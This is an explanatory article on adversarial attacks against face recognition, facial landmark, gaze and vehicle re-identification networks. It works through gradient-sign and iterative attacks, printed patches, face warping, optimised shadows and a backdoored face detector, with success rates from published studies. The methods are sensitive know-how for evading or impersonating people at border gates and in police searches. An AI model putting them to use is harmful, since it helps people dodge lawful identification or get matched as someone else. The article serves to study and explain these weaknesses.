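# Facial recognition and vehicle re-identification models and their vulnerability to perturbation

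## How cameras match faces and vehicles, and why small changes can mislead them

Facial recognition software matches one image of a face to another. Vehicle re-identification, or re-ID, software takes one camera's picture of a vehicle and looks for the same vehicle in pictures from other cameras, using its appearance rather than its number plate. Border agencies, police forces, banks, phone makers and traffic authorities rely on one or both. The two technologies use the same kind of neural network and share a weakness. Someone who can alter the image, or the face or vehicle itself, can often find a small change that makes the system miss a true match or report a false one. Researchers call such a deliberate change a perturbation and the resulting image an adversarial example.

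The idea of identifying people by their faces dates to the 1960s, and the first successful system to the early 1990s, according to Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*. Progress was then slow until 2014, when a nine-layer network called DeepFace, trained on four million images, came close to human performance on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs collected from the web. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that faint, carefully calculated noise could make image networks misclassify pictures that looked unchanged to a person.

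### One face, from camera to decision

At an automatic border gate, a camera photographs the traveller, and software has to decide whether the picture shows the person in the passport photo. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe this software as a chain of steps, each working on the output of the one before.

First, a detection network such as MTCNN or RetinaFace draws a box around the face in the picture. A second network then finds the landmarks, which are fixed points such as the eye corners and the tip of the nose. Khabarlak and Koriashkina (2021), in *Fast Facial Landmark Detection and Applications*, define this task as a function from an image to a table with one row per landmark and two columns for its horizontal and vertical position. The number of rows depends on the training data. The widely used 300W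 dataset marks 68 points on each face, and WFLW marks 98.

This network has two common designs. Coordinate regression networks output the landmark positions directly. Heat-map networks produce a coarse grid for each landmark, in which each cell holds roughly the probability that the landmark lies there, and the cell with the highest value gives the position. Hourglass, a popular heat-map network, takes a 256 × 256 pixel image and produces 64 × 64 maps, so each cell covers a 4 × 4 block of pixels in the original. Researchers score both designs by the average distance between predicted and true points, divided by a measure of face size such as the distance between the eyes. On some datasets, they also count failures, which are faces where this error exceeds 10%.

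The next step, alignment, depends on these landmarks. In the simplest version, the software rotates, scales and shifts the face until the eyes sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential 2015 recogniser, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors. Alignment also gives an attacker a second target, because misplaced landmarks make the software align the face wrongly before it reaches the recogniser.

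The recognition network turns the aligned crop, often 112 × 112 pixels, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (commonly 512). Faces are compared by the distance between their embeddings, and training shapes that distance. No single number stands for nose length or eye colour. FaceNet learned from triplets, each with two photos of one person and a third of somebody else. Training adjusted the network whenever the matching photos were not closer together than the mismatched pair by a set margin. Later recognisers such as CosFace and ArcFace build the margin into the angles between embeddings. Both methods produce a general measure of likeness that works on people who were never in the training data, as an airport system must.

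The last step compares the two embeddings, *a* from the live picture and *b* from the passport. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The gate accepts the traveller if the score reaches a threshold, so if the threshold is 0.35 and the live picture scores 0.42, the gate opens.

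*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that developers pick their own scales for scores, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that none of the scores are probabilities. A score of 0.42 therefore does not mean a 42% chance that the two people are the same. NIST runs the main public tests of face recognition. A threshold can only be interpreted by the errors it produces. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of one person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second.

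### Searching a gallery of faces

The border gate performs verification, which compares one face with one claimed identity. Identification is a one-to-many search in which police, for example, compare a picture of an unknown person (the probe) with a stored collection (the gallery). Re-ID also searches a gallery, but its images have no names attached, and the search returns other sightings of the same person or vehicle.

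Identification is harder than verification. If a threshold allows one false match per million comparisons, and a search compares a probe separately with each of the 1.6 million people in a gallery, a probe of someone who is not in the gallery will produce at least one false match about 80% of the time. The operator has to set a much stricter threshold, and will then miss more true matches. Some search algorithms do run one-to-one comparisons and then sort the results, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that others do not. For those, this calculation does not hold, and the false match rate has to be measured directly.

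NIST therefore measures searches separately. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them at or above the threshold. For police work, where an officer looks through the most similar faces, NIST recommends a measure based only on how high the right person ranks, with no threshold. No officer reviews the matches during aircraft boarding, so the two threshold-based rates are the relevant ones there.

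Error rates on good photographs are now very low. In NIST's one-to-one results of March 2026, an algorithm from the company Iris ID missed 1.08% of true matches when comparing border photos with one another, with the threshold set for one false match per million. That placed it 112th among more than 350 submissions in the category, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leaders have since come to score so closely on the older benchmarks that competition has moved to difficult images and to differences between demographic groups. The next round, in September, changed the order at the top but left the demographic gaps in place, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal,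 2026).

In a March 2025 result reported by Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, the 11th-place algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches comparing webcam pictures with 1.6 million police mugshots. Results are slightly worse when a match must also score above a threshold. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in 2024, with a false alarm in one search per thousand. NIST now requires developers new to the search test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparison, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

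All of these tests use pictures from border desks, visa offices, police stations and similar settings. Despite the low error rates in these tests, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to false face matches by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The tests also don't include anyone trying to fool the system. A 2019 NIST finding is more informative about how attacks might fare. For at least 5% of images, the search often returned the right person first, but with a weak score. A rank-based test counts those cases as successes, but in a system with a threshold their scores are close to the cutoff, so a small change to the image is enough to alter the result.

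### One vehicle, and a ranked list

Automatic licence plate readers (ALPRs) follow a car by reading its plate, but plates are often unreadable, and drivers remove, cover or fake them. Lou, Bai and colleagues give these reasons in *VERI-Wild* for matching vehicles by appearance.

Matching a vehicle takes fewer steps than matching a face. A detector draws a box around the car, and a network turns the crop into an embedding. The software measures the distance from this probe to every image in the gallery and ranks the gallery from nearest to farthest. (If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2s, where s is their cosine similarity, so sorting by distance and sorting by similarity give the same order.) The standard tests use only this ranking, with no threshold for deciding whether two images match. Attacks on re-ID therefore try to change the distances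 so that true sightings fall lower in the list.

Cars are hard to match across images because two white saloons of the same model may differ only in a sticker or an object behind the windscreen, while one car looks quite different from the front and from the side. In the dataset that Lou and colleagues assembled, one vehicle appears on 46 cameras.

Two measures summarise how good a ranked list is. Rank-1 is the share of probes for which the first result is correct. With Q probes, and g(q, 1) equal to 1 if the first result for probe q is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

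Rank-1 = [g(1, 1) + g(2, 1) + … + g(Q, 1)] / Q

Mean average precision, or mAP, takes account of all the correct images and how high each one stands. For a single probe, the average precision is

AP = [Σ P(k) · g(k)] / N

The sum runs over the ranked list of results. N is the number of correct images in the gallery, g(k) is 1 if the k-th result is correct and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of correct results among the first k. The mAP is the mean of AP over all probes. Suppose a car has three other images in the gallery, and the search puts them in places 1, 3 and 6. The precisions at those places are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so AP is 0.72. A second car has two images, in places 2 and 3, which gives an AP of 0.58. For these two probes, rank-1 is 50% and mAP is 65%. An attack that moved the first car's best image from place 1 to place 2 would lower rank-1 to zero but mAP only to 57%, so it helps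 to know which measure a paper reports.

Three datasets dominate vehicle research. Lou and colleagues built the largest of them and compare it with the other two.

| Dataset | Images | Vehicles | Cameras | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VehicleID | 221,763 | 26,267 | 12 | Front and rear views only, in daytime |
| VeRi-776 | 49,360 | 776 | 18 | Six views, one hour of one afternoon, about 1 km² |
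| VERI-Wild | 416,314 | 40,671 | 174 | Any view, day and night for a month, over 200 km² |

By 2021, the best published networks had passed 95% rank-1 and 80% mAP on VeRi-776. These numbers are less reliable than the ones for faces. Vehicle re-ID has no ongoing public test on the scale of NIST's, so developers mostly score their own networks. The test portion of VeRi-776 holds 200 vehicles, all filmed between four and five o'clock on the same day, so it doesn't test whether a network can match a car at noon with the same car in the rain at night.

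### Why a small change can move the score

A face crop of 112 × 112 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 37,632 inputs. Each slightly influences the final similarity score. The gradient gives the rate at which the score rises or falls as each input increases. Developers train the network by computing gradients and using them to adjust its internal weights. An attacker runs the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture instead.

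Write *x* for the image, δ for the change and *g* for the gradient. For small changes the new score is roughly

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker works under a budget ε, the most that any single input may change. To pull the score down as far as the budget allows, the attacker should move every input by the full ε, darkening those with a positive gradient and brightening those with a negative one:

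δ = −ε · sign(g)

This is the one-step attack, or fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. They designed it for image classifiers, where the attacker adds ε times the sign of the gradient of the network's error to the image. For faces, the attacker uses the similarity score instead of the error. The attack takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

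Return to the traveller, whose live picture scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.35. Let the budget be 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness that an ordinary digital image can show, about 3% of the full range. Assume also that every input has a gradient of size 0.0001. That figure is an assumption for the sake of the example, and no one measured it on a real network. Each input then shifts the score by 0.0001 × 8/255, or about three millionths. But there are 37,632 of them and they all pull in the same direction, so the total is

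37,632 × 0.0001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.118

The score falls from 0.42 to 0.30, and the gate stays shut. Even a budget of 5/255 would have been enough.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The typical shift is √37,632 × 0.0001 × 8/255, or about 0.0006. The calculated pattern is 194 times as effective as noise that would look much the same to a passer-by. This largely explains why a recogniser can cope with grain, compression and poor light but still fail against a faint, calculated pattern.

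The result depends on the assumed gradient. If the gradient were half as large, the score would drop only to 0.36 and the traveller would still get through. Real gradients also vary from pixel to pixel, and inputs that are already fully black or white can change in only one direction. The larger limitation is that the formula treats the network as linear. In practice the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the signs calculated at the start may become wrong partway through the change.

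Repeated attacks deal with that. The attacker takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient on the altered image, and steps again:

x′ = clip(x − α · sign(g))

Here *x* is the current image, and *clip* moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit and keeps every value within the valid range for an image. Researchers call this projected gradient descent or the basic iterative method. It needs one gradient calculation per round, but it usually does more damage than a single step with the same ε, so the one-step attack alone is a weak test of a defence.

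Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer, without setting a limit on its size in advance. Other attacks limit the total size of the change but let a few pixels change a lot. Success rates measured under these different rules are not directly comparable, and a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the limit on the change.

### What the attacker knows and wants

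The calculation above requires the network's weights. Vakhshiteh and colleagues call this a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's design and parameters, and sometimes its training data. In a black-box attack, the target's workings are hidden, as they normally are with a commercial product. The attacker may then train or download a substitute network, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Transfer is easier when the two networks differ only in their training data than when their designs differ as well. If the target returns its scores, the attacker can instead submit many slightly different images and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. Kilany and Mahfouz add an intermediate case in which the attacker needs the target only while training a second network, which can then generate perturbations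 without it.

Attacks also differ in whether they aim at evasion or impersonation. Evasion means not being matched; papers on faces often call it dodging, and Kilany and Mahfouz call it obfuscation. Impersonation means being matched to a particular other person, vehicle or plate. Evasion is generally easier, probably because the attacker only has to move the embedding away from one point, in any direction, while impersonation requires moving it close to a particular point. In the border example, evasion took a drop of 0.07 in the similarity score, but a stranger who began at 0.05 against the same passport would need a rise of 0.30. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier, so an operator cannot defend against both by adjusting the threshold.

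In the security literature, "evasion" also means any attack on a finished system, whatever its aim. This differs from poisoning, in which the attacker slips altered images into the training data so that the network learns something wrong. A poisoner has to act before or during training and may wait months for the effect.

### From pixels to printed patterns

The attacks described so far require the attacker to edit the image file. A person walking past a camera cannot do that and has to wear or carry the perturbation instead. A printed pattern computed for one exact image usually stops working because the head turns, the light changes, or the camera is further away than planned, and the pattern's pixels no longer land where they were calculated to.

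Researchers who make printed attacks use two tools against this. The first is expectation over transformation. The attacker writes down the range of conditions that the pattern is likely to meet, such as rotations, distances, brightness levels and amounts of blur, and then looks for a pattern that works on average across all of them. For evasion, the quantity to minimise is

E[ s(t(x, p), y) ]

where *p* is the pattern, *t* is a random set of viewing conditions that places the pattern on the face or car in image *x* and distorts the result, *y* is the stored image to avoid, and E stands for the average over many draws of *t*. In each round the program draws a batch of conditions, computes the gradient for each, and follows the mean. Features that help in only one view cancel out, and features that help in most views build up. The pattern pays for this in strength, since it is weaker in any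 one view than a pattern made for that view alone. It also carries no promise about conditions outside the chosen range. A pattern prepared for daylight at five metres may fail at dusk or at twenty.

The second tool is a smoothness penalty called total variation. Left alone, the gradient method tends to produce fine speckle, and speckle does not survive the trip through a printer and a lens. Picture a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. From far enough away, each sensor element in the camera takes in several squares at once and records plain grey, and the pattern is gone. Total variation puts a number on this kind of roughness. In its simplest form it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

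TV(p) = Σ ( |p(i, j) − p(i+1, j)| + |p(i, j) − p(i, j+1)| )

An eight-by-eight checkerboard, with black as 0 and white as 1, has 112 pairs of neighbouring squares, and every pair differs, so its total variation is 112. If the left half of the board is black and the right half white, only the eight pairs along the dividing line differ, so the total variation is 8. A camera can still distinguish the two halves from far away.

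The attacker adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the average score and minimises the sum. If λ is too small, the pattern works on a screen but fails in front of a camera. If λ is too large, the pattern becomes a smooth patch of colour that prints well but has little effect on the match.

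## Attacks on face detectors, landmark networks and pose networks

A recogniser can match a face only after a detector has found it and a landmark network has located its eyes, nose and mouth. An attacker can therefore target one of these earlier steps instead of the recogniser. Researchers ran the main experiments on such attacks between 2018 and 2022, using the networks of that period, and all but one altered image files rather than anything in front of a camera.

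### Hiding a face from the detector

The exception is a set of printed patches for the face. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues, 2019) designed them with both expectation over transformation and total variation to stop a camera from finding a face. MTCNN is a chain of three small networks. The first scans shrunken copies of the picture through a 12 × 12 pixel window and proposes regions that might hold a face. The second refines the proposals, and the third places the landmarks. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues expected the small window to make MTCNN hard to fool, since a small mark on a face should not disturb it much.

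They attacked only the first network, because a region that it rejects never reaches the other two. They photographed a person in different head positions and slightly different light, with a printed grid on the face to show how a flat patch would bend there. A program then pasted the current patches onto a batch of these photos, ran the first network on the three image sizes that contributed most to detection, and adjusted the patches to lower the face probability. The quantity it minimised was

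L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + α · TV + β · B

where the first three terms are the face scores at the three sizes, TV is total variation, and B penalises black ink so that a patterned surgical mask looks less odd.

The team printed the patches on an ordinary black-and-white printer, placing one version on a surgical mask and the other directly on the cheeks. They filmed both close up, at mid-range and from far away, and averaged the results over 1,000 frames for each detector setting. MTCNN missed the face much more often with either version. But the patches did not work well on people whose photos had not been used to make them, so a pattern of this kind has to be computed for its wearer. Computing it also requires full access to the detector.

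Later work has studied remote patches, which are placed in the scene but not on the object they are meant to hide. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) uses them against face detectors.

### Moving many landmarks at once

An attacker can fool an image classifier by making one wrong label score higher than the right one. A heat-map landmark network instead outputs a separate map for each landmark, which means 98 maps if it was trained on the WFLW dataset. A landmark moves only when another cell in its map scores higher than the original peak, and it moves far only if that cell is far away. Moving a few landmarks achieves little because the rest still outline the face correctly, so the attacker has to do this in most of the maps with one altered image and one perturbation budget.

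*Landmark Breaker* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) was the first attack designed for landmark networks. It was meant to protect people from deepfakes by having them add the perturbation to photos or videos before posting them. Face-swapping software uses landmarks to align the victim's face before a network generates the new one, and again to blend the new face into the frame, so wrong landmarks should spoil the fake.

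The attack starts by running the landmark network on the clean image and storing its heat maps h₁ to hₖ. It then looks for an altered image whose maps ĥ₁ to ĥₖ resemble the stored ones as little as possible, by minimising

L = Σ (hᵢ · ĥᵢ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖ĥᵢ‖)

This loss is the cosine similarity from the face-matching step, applied to heat maps and summed over all landmarks. Suppose a map has four cells with values 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the attack changes them to 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, the peak moves from the second cell to the first and the similarity drops from 1 to 0.12. Every landmark counts equally in the sum, however strong its map is, so the attack cannot achieve a low total by disrupting only a few strong maps. The loss also doesn't specify where the landmarks should move, as long as they leave their original positions.

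Sun and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by at most 15 of its 255 steps. They used the repeated attack with one addition, called momentum. Each round combines the new gradient *g* with the direction *m* of the previous rounds:

m′ = λm + g / ‖g‖₁

x′ = clip(x − α · sign(m′))

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in *g*, and λ, set to 0.5, controls how quickly earlier gradients lose influence. Momentum keeps the attack from reversing direction whenever a single gradient points the other way. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds with a step of one brightness level, and rounds after about the 17th made little difference.

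The tests used 600 frames from 36 videos of six celebrities and targeted three landmark networks, FAN, HRNet and AVS-SAN. The table gives the average landmark error as a fraction of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. The last column compares the deepfake made from the attacked frames with the one made from clean frames, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Network attacked | Error, clean | Error, attacked | After JPEG compression (quality 75) | After two rounds of video compression | Similarity of deepfake |
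|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| HRNet | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| AVS-SAN | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

An error of 0.87 means the average landmark was almost a full eye-to-eye width from its correct position. HRNet's clean error is zero because the videos had no marked landmarks, so Sun and colleagues used HRNet's own output on the clean frames as the ground truth. This shortcut hardly affects the conclusion because the shifts are so large.

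Some of the damage to the deepfake could come from the noise itself rather than from misplaced landmarks. In the same experiment, when the face-swapping software used HRNet, frames perturbed to attack FAN barely moved the landmarks (an error of 0.05), and the deepfake's similarity was 0.89. When the software used FAN, the same frames gave a similarity of 0.68. So the noise alone lowers the similarity by about 0.11, and misplaced landmarks lower it by a further 0.21.

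That check also shows that the perturbation does not transfer to other networks, which is the method's main weakness. On networks it was not made for, the error never rose above 0.09, which was AVS-SAN's error on clean frames. Sun and colleagues tried two techniques that help attacks on classifiers transfer: randomly resizing and padding the image in every round, and alternating between two attack methods. Neither helped, and both weakened the attack on the original target, with FAN's error falling from 0.87 to about 0.23. They suspect that the number of points prevents transfer, since shifting a minority of them does not change the overall prediction. A deepfake maker can therefore defeat the protection on a posted video by using another landmark network. Against HRNet, saving the picture as an ordinary JPEG also removes most of the protection.

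The one-step attack failed almost completely here, raising the three errors only to between 0.04 and 0.10, although it damaged the frames more visibly than the repeated version did. A single gradient apparently works poorly for moving 98 peaks at once.

### Edited features and shadows

Sun and colleagues limited how far each pixel could change. Other researchers dropped that limit and made changes that look like things that might appear on a real face.

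Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, start from an image generator that can add glasses to a portrait, make the skin paler or change the hair colour. The generator first turns the portrait into an internal grid of features and then turns the grid back into a picture. The attack takes two such grids, F for the original portrait and F′ for the edited one, and mixes them:

F* = β ⊙ F + (1 − β) ⊙ F′

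The symbol ⊙ means each entry of the grid has its own mixing weight in β. The attacker uses gradients to adjust these thousands of weights until the final image misleads the target network, and a smoothness penalty keeps neighbouring weights similar. The result looks roughly like the same person with new glasses.

Qiu and colleagues developed the method mainly against recognisers, but they also tried it on FAN with two goals. "Rotating Eyes" is to make the eye landmarks appear turned by 90 degrees, and "Out of Region" is to place all 68 landmarks outside a box in the middle of the picture. Both goals require a specific result, so they are harder to achieve than Landmark Breaker's goal of moving the points anywhere.

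The rotating-eyes score was 28.0% on unaltered portraits and fell to 8.6% when the attack added or removed eyeglasses, 10.7% with pale skin, and 23.4% with arched eyebrows. The out-of-region score fell from 46.0% to 7.5% with eyeglasses and 33.9% with arched eyebrows. Lower scores are better for the attacker, but the paper defines the first score as distance from the true landmarks and the second as the share of points outside the box, and a successful attack should raise both. The numbers make sense if the first is the distance from the attacker's chosen positions and the second is the share of points still inside the box. On that reading, the best edits got most of the way to both goals. The order of the edits is also plausible, since glasses and skin tone change a large area around many landmarks and eyebrows change a narrow strip.

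*Benchmarking Shadow Removal for Facial Landmark Detection and Beyond* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies how badly shadows, an even more ordinary change, disturb landmark networks, and uses an attack to find the worst ones. The attack darkens part of a portrait using a physical model of light, so that the shadow follows the depth of the face and its edges blur as they do on skin. It starts with one of 132 silhouettes of natural objects, then follows the gradient of the landmark error over 40 rounds to adjust the shadow's darkness, outline, position, size and slant.

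The test of the shadow attack used the 689 test portraits of the 300W dataset. Optimised shadows raised the average error of SAN, a landmark network, from 4.05% of the distance between the eyes to 10.22%, just past the 10% cut-off for a failure. Unoptimised light shadows raised SAN's error by about a tenth, and unoptimised heavy ones raised it to 6.26%. Heavy shadows therefore cause about 36% of the increase seen with optimised shadows, and the rest comes from choosing the shape and position.

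Fu and colleagues also tested 100 real photographs of nine people standing in ordinary outdoor shadows. They did not physically recreate the computed shadows, so the 10.22% applies only to edited images. A shadow-removal network cut SAN's error on the attacked portraits by 58.5%, to roughly its level on clean ones, although the network had been trained on shadows from the same attack.

### Warping a face to fool the recogniser

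In all of these attacks, the landmark network makes the mistake. In the next two, the landmark network finds the points correctly, and the attacker then moves them, warping the face so that the recogniser identifies the wrong person.

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, call their method fast landmark manipulation. It gives each landmark pᵢ = (uᵢ, vᵢ) a small displacement fᵢ:

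pᵢ′ = pᵢ + fᵢ, or (uᵢ′, vᵢ′) = (uᵢ + Δuᵢ, vᵢ + Δvᵢ)

A smooth warp, like stretching a photo printed on rubber, then carries every old landmark to its new position and takes the surrounding pixels along. Because the warp is differentiable, the attacker can compute how the recogniser's error changes as each landmark moves, and can apply the sign method to positions instead of brightness:

f′ = f + ε · sign(∇L)

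Here ε is the step size for the landmarks, and L is the recogniser's error minus a penalty on the average squared displacement. The attack adjusts two coordinates for each of a face's 68 landmarks, or 136 numbers, compared with the 37,632 inputs of a small face crop. An earlier warping attack, stAdv, computed a displacement for every pixel and took 27 seconds per image. Fast landmark manipulation took an eighth of a second and on average fewer than three rounds.

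The target was a FaceNet model trained to tell 10,575 people apart, and the attack changed its answer for 99.86% of faces. A second version keeps the face more natural by shifting and resizing whole features, such as the nose, and by keeping the eyes level and equal in size. It changed the model's answer for 99.96% of faces. Dabouei and colleagues also ran both attacks on one part of the face at a time.

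| Part moved | Success, free landmarks | Success, whole features |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| Eyebrows | 61.9% | 79.5% |
| Eyes | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Mouth | 49.3% | 77.1% |
| Jaw | 12.5% | 49.3% |
| All | 99.86% | 99.96% |

The 99.86% success rate was measured in conditions that favoured the attacker. Dabouei and colleagues had full access to the network and counted any wrong name among the 10,575 as a success. A border gate runs a different test, comparing two embeddings against a threshold. The more general finding is that adversarial training, which teaches a network with attacked images, does not protect well against changed geometry when those images have only altered brightness, as they usually do. Against three networks trained this way, the ordinary one-step attack succeeded on 16% to 19% of faces, while the two warping attacks succeeded on 54% to 67%.

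Alignment doesn't remove the warp either, because it can rotate, resize and shift a face as a whole but cannot narrow a nose that someone has widened. Dabouei and colleagues had in mind systems in which people submit their own photo for registration. An operator can inspect the photo for as long as necessary, and would spot speckled noise more easily than a slightly different nose. An attacker whose warped photo is accepted may avoid identification for years.

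The same idea works without access to the network if the attacker can submit a few pictures and see the answers. *RAF* (Kasichainula, Mansourifar and Shi, 2022) used an off-the-shelf program that moves landmarks to raise eyebrows, add a smile or stretch the nose. The researchers sent the warped celebrity portraits to Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that names famous people in photos, and allowed fewer than four attempts per face. Stretching the nose worked best for evasion, stopping Rekognition from naming the person in 184 images from the CelebA dataset, 147 from CASIA-WebFace and 68 from a set the researchers collected themselves.

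These counts cannot be turned into success rates because the paper does not give the number of warped images the team submitted for each. The impersonation counts, which cover any wrong name Rekognition returned, are also odd. For five of the nine combinations of warp and dataset, the impersonation count equals the evasion count, although a single answer cannot both name the wrong person and name nobody. The test does show that mild warps of a portrait could defeat a commercial recogniser in 2022, but Amazon's current service may respond differently.

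### Gaze, head pose and body joints

A landmark network outputs positions, and a pose network outputs angles or joints. Gaze estimation networks, for instance, work out from an ordinary camera image where a person is looking. Engineers use them for typing by eye and for unlocking devices. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tried to make four such networks report a direction of the attacker's choice. They picked four targets, each 45 degrees up or down and 45 degrees to one side. The attack minimised the angle between the network's answer *v* and the target *t*:

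angle = arccos[ (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖) ]

A small angle therefore means a successful attack. Against the Full-Face network, a perturbation budget of 4/255 brought the output to within 1.3 degrees of the target on average. Gaze-Net's outputs were still 40 degrees from the target at 8/255 and came within 2 degrees only at 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range. A third network, RT-GENE, fell between the two.

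The fourth network, CA-Net, stayed about 37 degrees from the target even at a perturbation size of 64/255. It estimates a rough direction from the whole face, then corrects it using both eyes. For any one target, its outputs under attack clustered around a direction far from that target, and the average error ranged from 26 to 47 degrees depending on the target and the dataset. The paper concludes that CA-Net is robust. That may overstate the result, because the paper used the same general method on all four networks, with the face and eye images attacked separately, and did not design an attack around CA-Net's two stages.

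They also limited the attack on Full-Face to parts of the picture. Changing only the eyes brought the network's output to within 0.3 degrees of the target, while changing only the nose left it 30 degrees off. Changing everything except the eyes, nose and mouth still brought it to within about 1 degree, so preventing changes to the eyes would not have protected this network.

To approximate a physical object more closely, Xu and colleagues computed one round patch for all photos of a person. They placed it on the face, clear of the landmarks so that a detector would still find the face. With no smoothness penalty, the predicted angles came within 10 degrees of the target. The gap grew to 18 degrees with a moderate penalty and to 38 with a strong one, which removed most of the patch's effect. The researchers added the patch digitally and reported no test with a printed one. They expected a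 printed patch to work less well, partly because printed colours differ from those on a screen.

Software often estimates head pose by fitting the detected landmarks to a three-dimensional model of a head. When a head turns more than about 45 degrees, some landmarks disappear from view, and many systems use a network that estimates the angles from the image without landmarks. A perturbation that moves most of the landmarks would also corrupt a pose estimate based on them, though Sun and colleagues did not measure this. It would not necessarily affect an estimate made without landmarks.

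Face and body pose systems often share the same underlying design, as Khabarlak and Koriashkina point out. The Hourglass network was originally built for body pose, and it too produces one heat map per joint. Houdini, the attack objective that Qiu and colleagues used against FAN, came from 2017 work by Cisse and colleagues that included body pose among its targets. One could write the same kind of loss for a car's wheels and headlamps, but none of the experiments described here involved vehicles, so their numbers should not be applied to vehicles.

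### One misaligned face

A recogniser receives only the crop that the software makes using the landmarks. Suppose the eyes in a photo are level and 90 pixels apart, and the recogniser takes crops in which they are level and 36 pixels apart. The software shrinks the photo to 40% of its size, so the middle of the mouth moves from 95 pixels below the eyes to 38.

If a perturbation moves one eye landmark down by 30 pixels, a third of the distance between the eyes, the line between the two landmarks slopes by 18 degrees, and the software turns the whole face by 18 degrees to level it. The sloping line is also longer, at 95 pixels, so the software shrinks the face about 5% too much. Almost every feature is then out of position in the finished 112-pixel crop. The mouth is off by 13 pixels, and the eye whose landmark moved is off by 11.

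The recogniser has no output for "badly aligned", so unless the software checks the crop first, it turns this crop into an embedding as usual and the error carries into the comparison. The tilted face will usually produce an embedding further from the one in the passport. In the border example, a loss of just over 0.07 in the traveller's similarity score would keep the gate shut. None of the landmark experiments measured how much similarity is lost. FaceNet's high accuracy without alignment showed that recognisers tolerate some misalignment, but that test used ordinary photos in which nobody had tried to tilt the face. Landmark Breaker's average error of 0.87 is more than twice the shift in this example, and would often leave much of the face outside the crop.

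Alignment is also harder to attack when it uses more points. If a program aligns by two eyes, an error in either one can misalign the face. If it instead fits all 68 landmarks, a 30-pixel error in a single point moves their average position by less than half a pixel, so the attacker again has to shift most of the maps at once.

A newer attack corrupts the network before anyone installs it, so the attacker does not need to compute a perturbation for each photo. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a Landmark Shift Attack on detectors that output both a box and landmarks. It uses a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The detector works normally until a chosen trigger appears in the picture, and then it reports shifted landmarks. The attacker needs access to the training data or to the finished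 model before the operator receives it. The paper also demonstrates a second backdoor that makes a detector report faces where there are none.

Misalignment is mainly useful for evasion, because a tilted crop pushes the embedding away from the right person but gives the attacker little control over whom it then resembles. The damage lasts longest when the misalignment happens at enrolment, because the faulty embedding stays in the gallery and the system compares every later, correctly aligned photo of that person with it.

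## Attacks on face matching, from altered pixels to glasses and make-up

The most direct way to defeat a recogniser is to leave detection and alignment alone and move the embedding itself. Write f(x) for the embedding of photo x, s for cosine similarity and τ for the threshold. For evasion, the attacker takes another photo *y* of the same person and solves

minimise s( f(x + δ), f(y) ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

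The attack succeeds when the score falls below τ. For impersonation, the attacker takes a photo *t* of somebody else and solves

maximise s( f(x + δ), f(t) ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

An impersonation attack succeeds when the similarity score reaches the match threshold τ. The repeated gradient attack can be used for impersonation or evasion by changing the sign of the gradient step, but impersonation is much harder.

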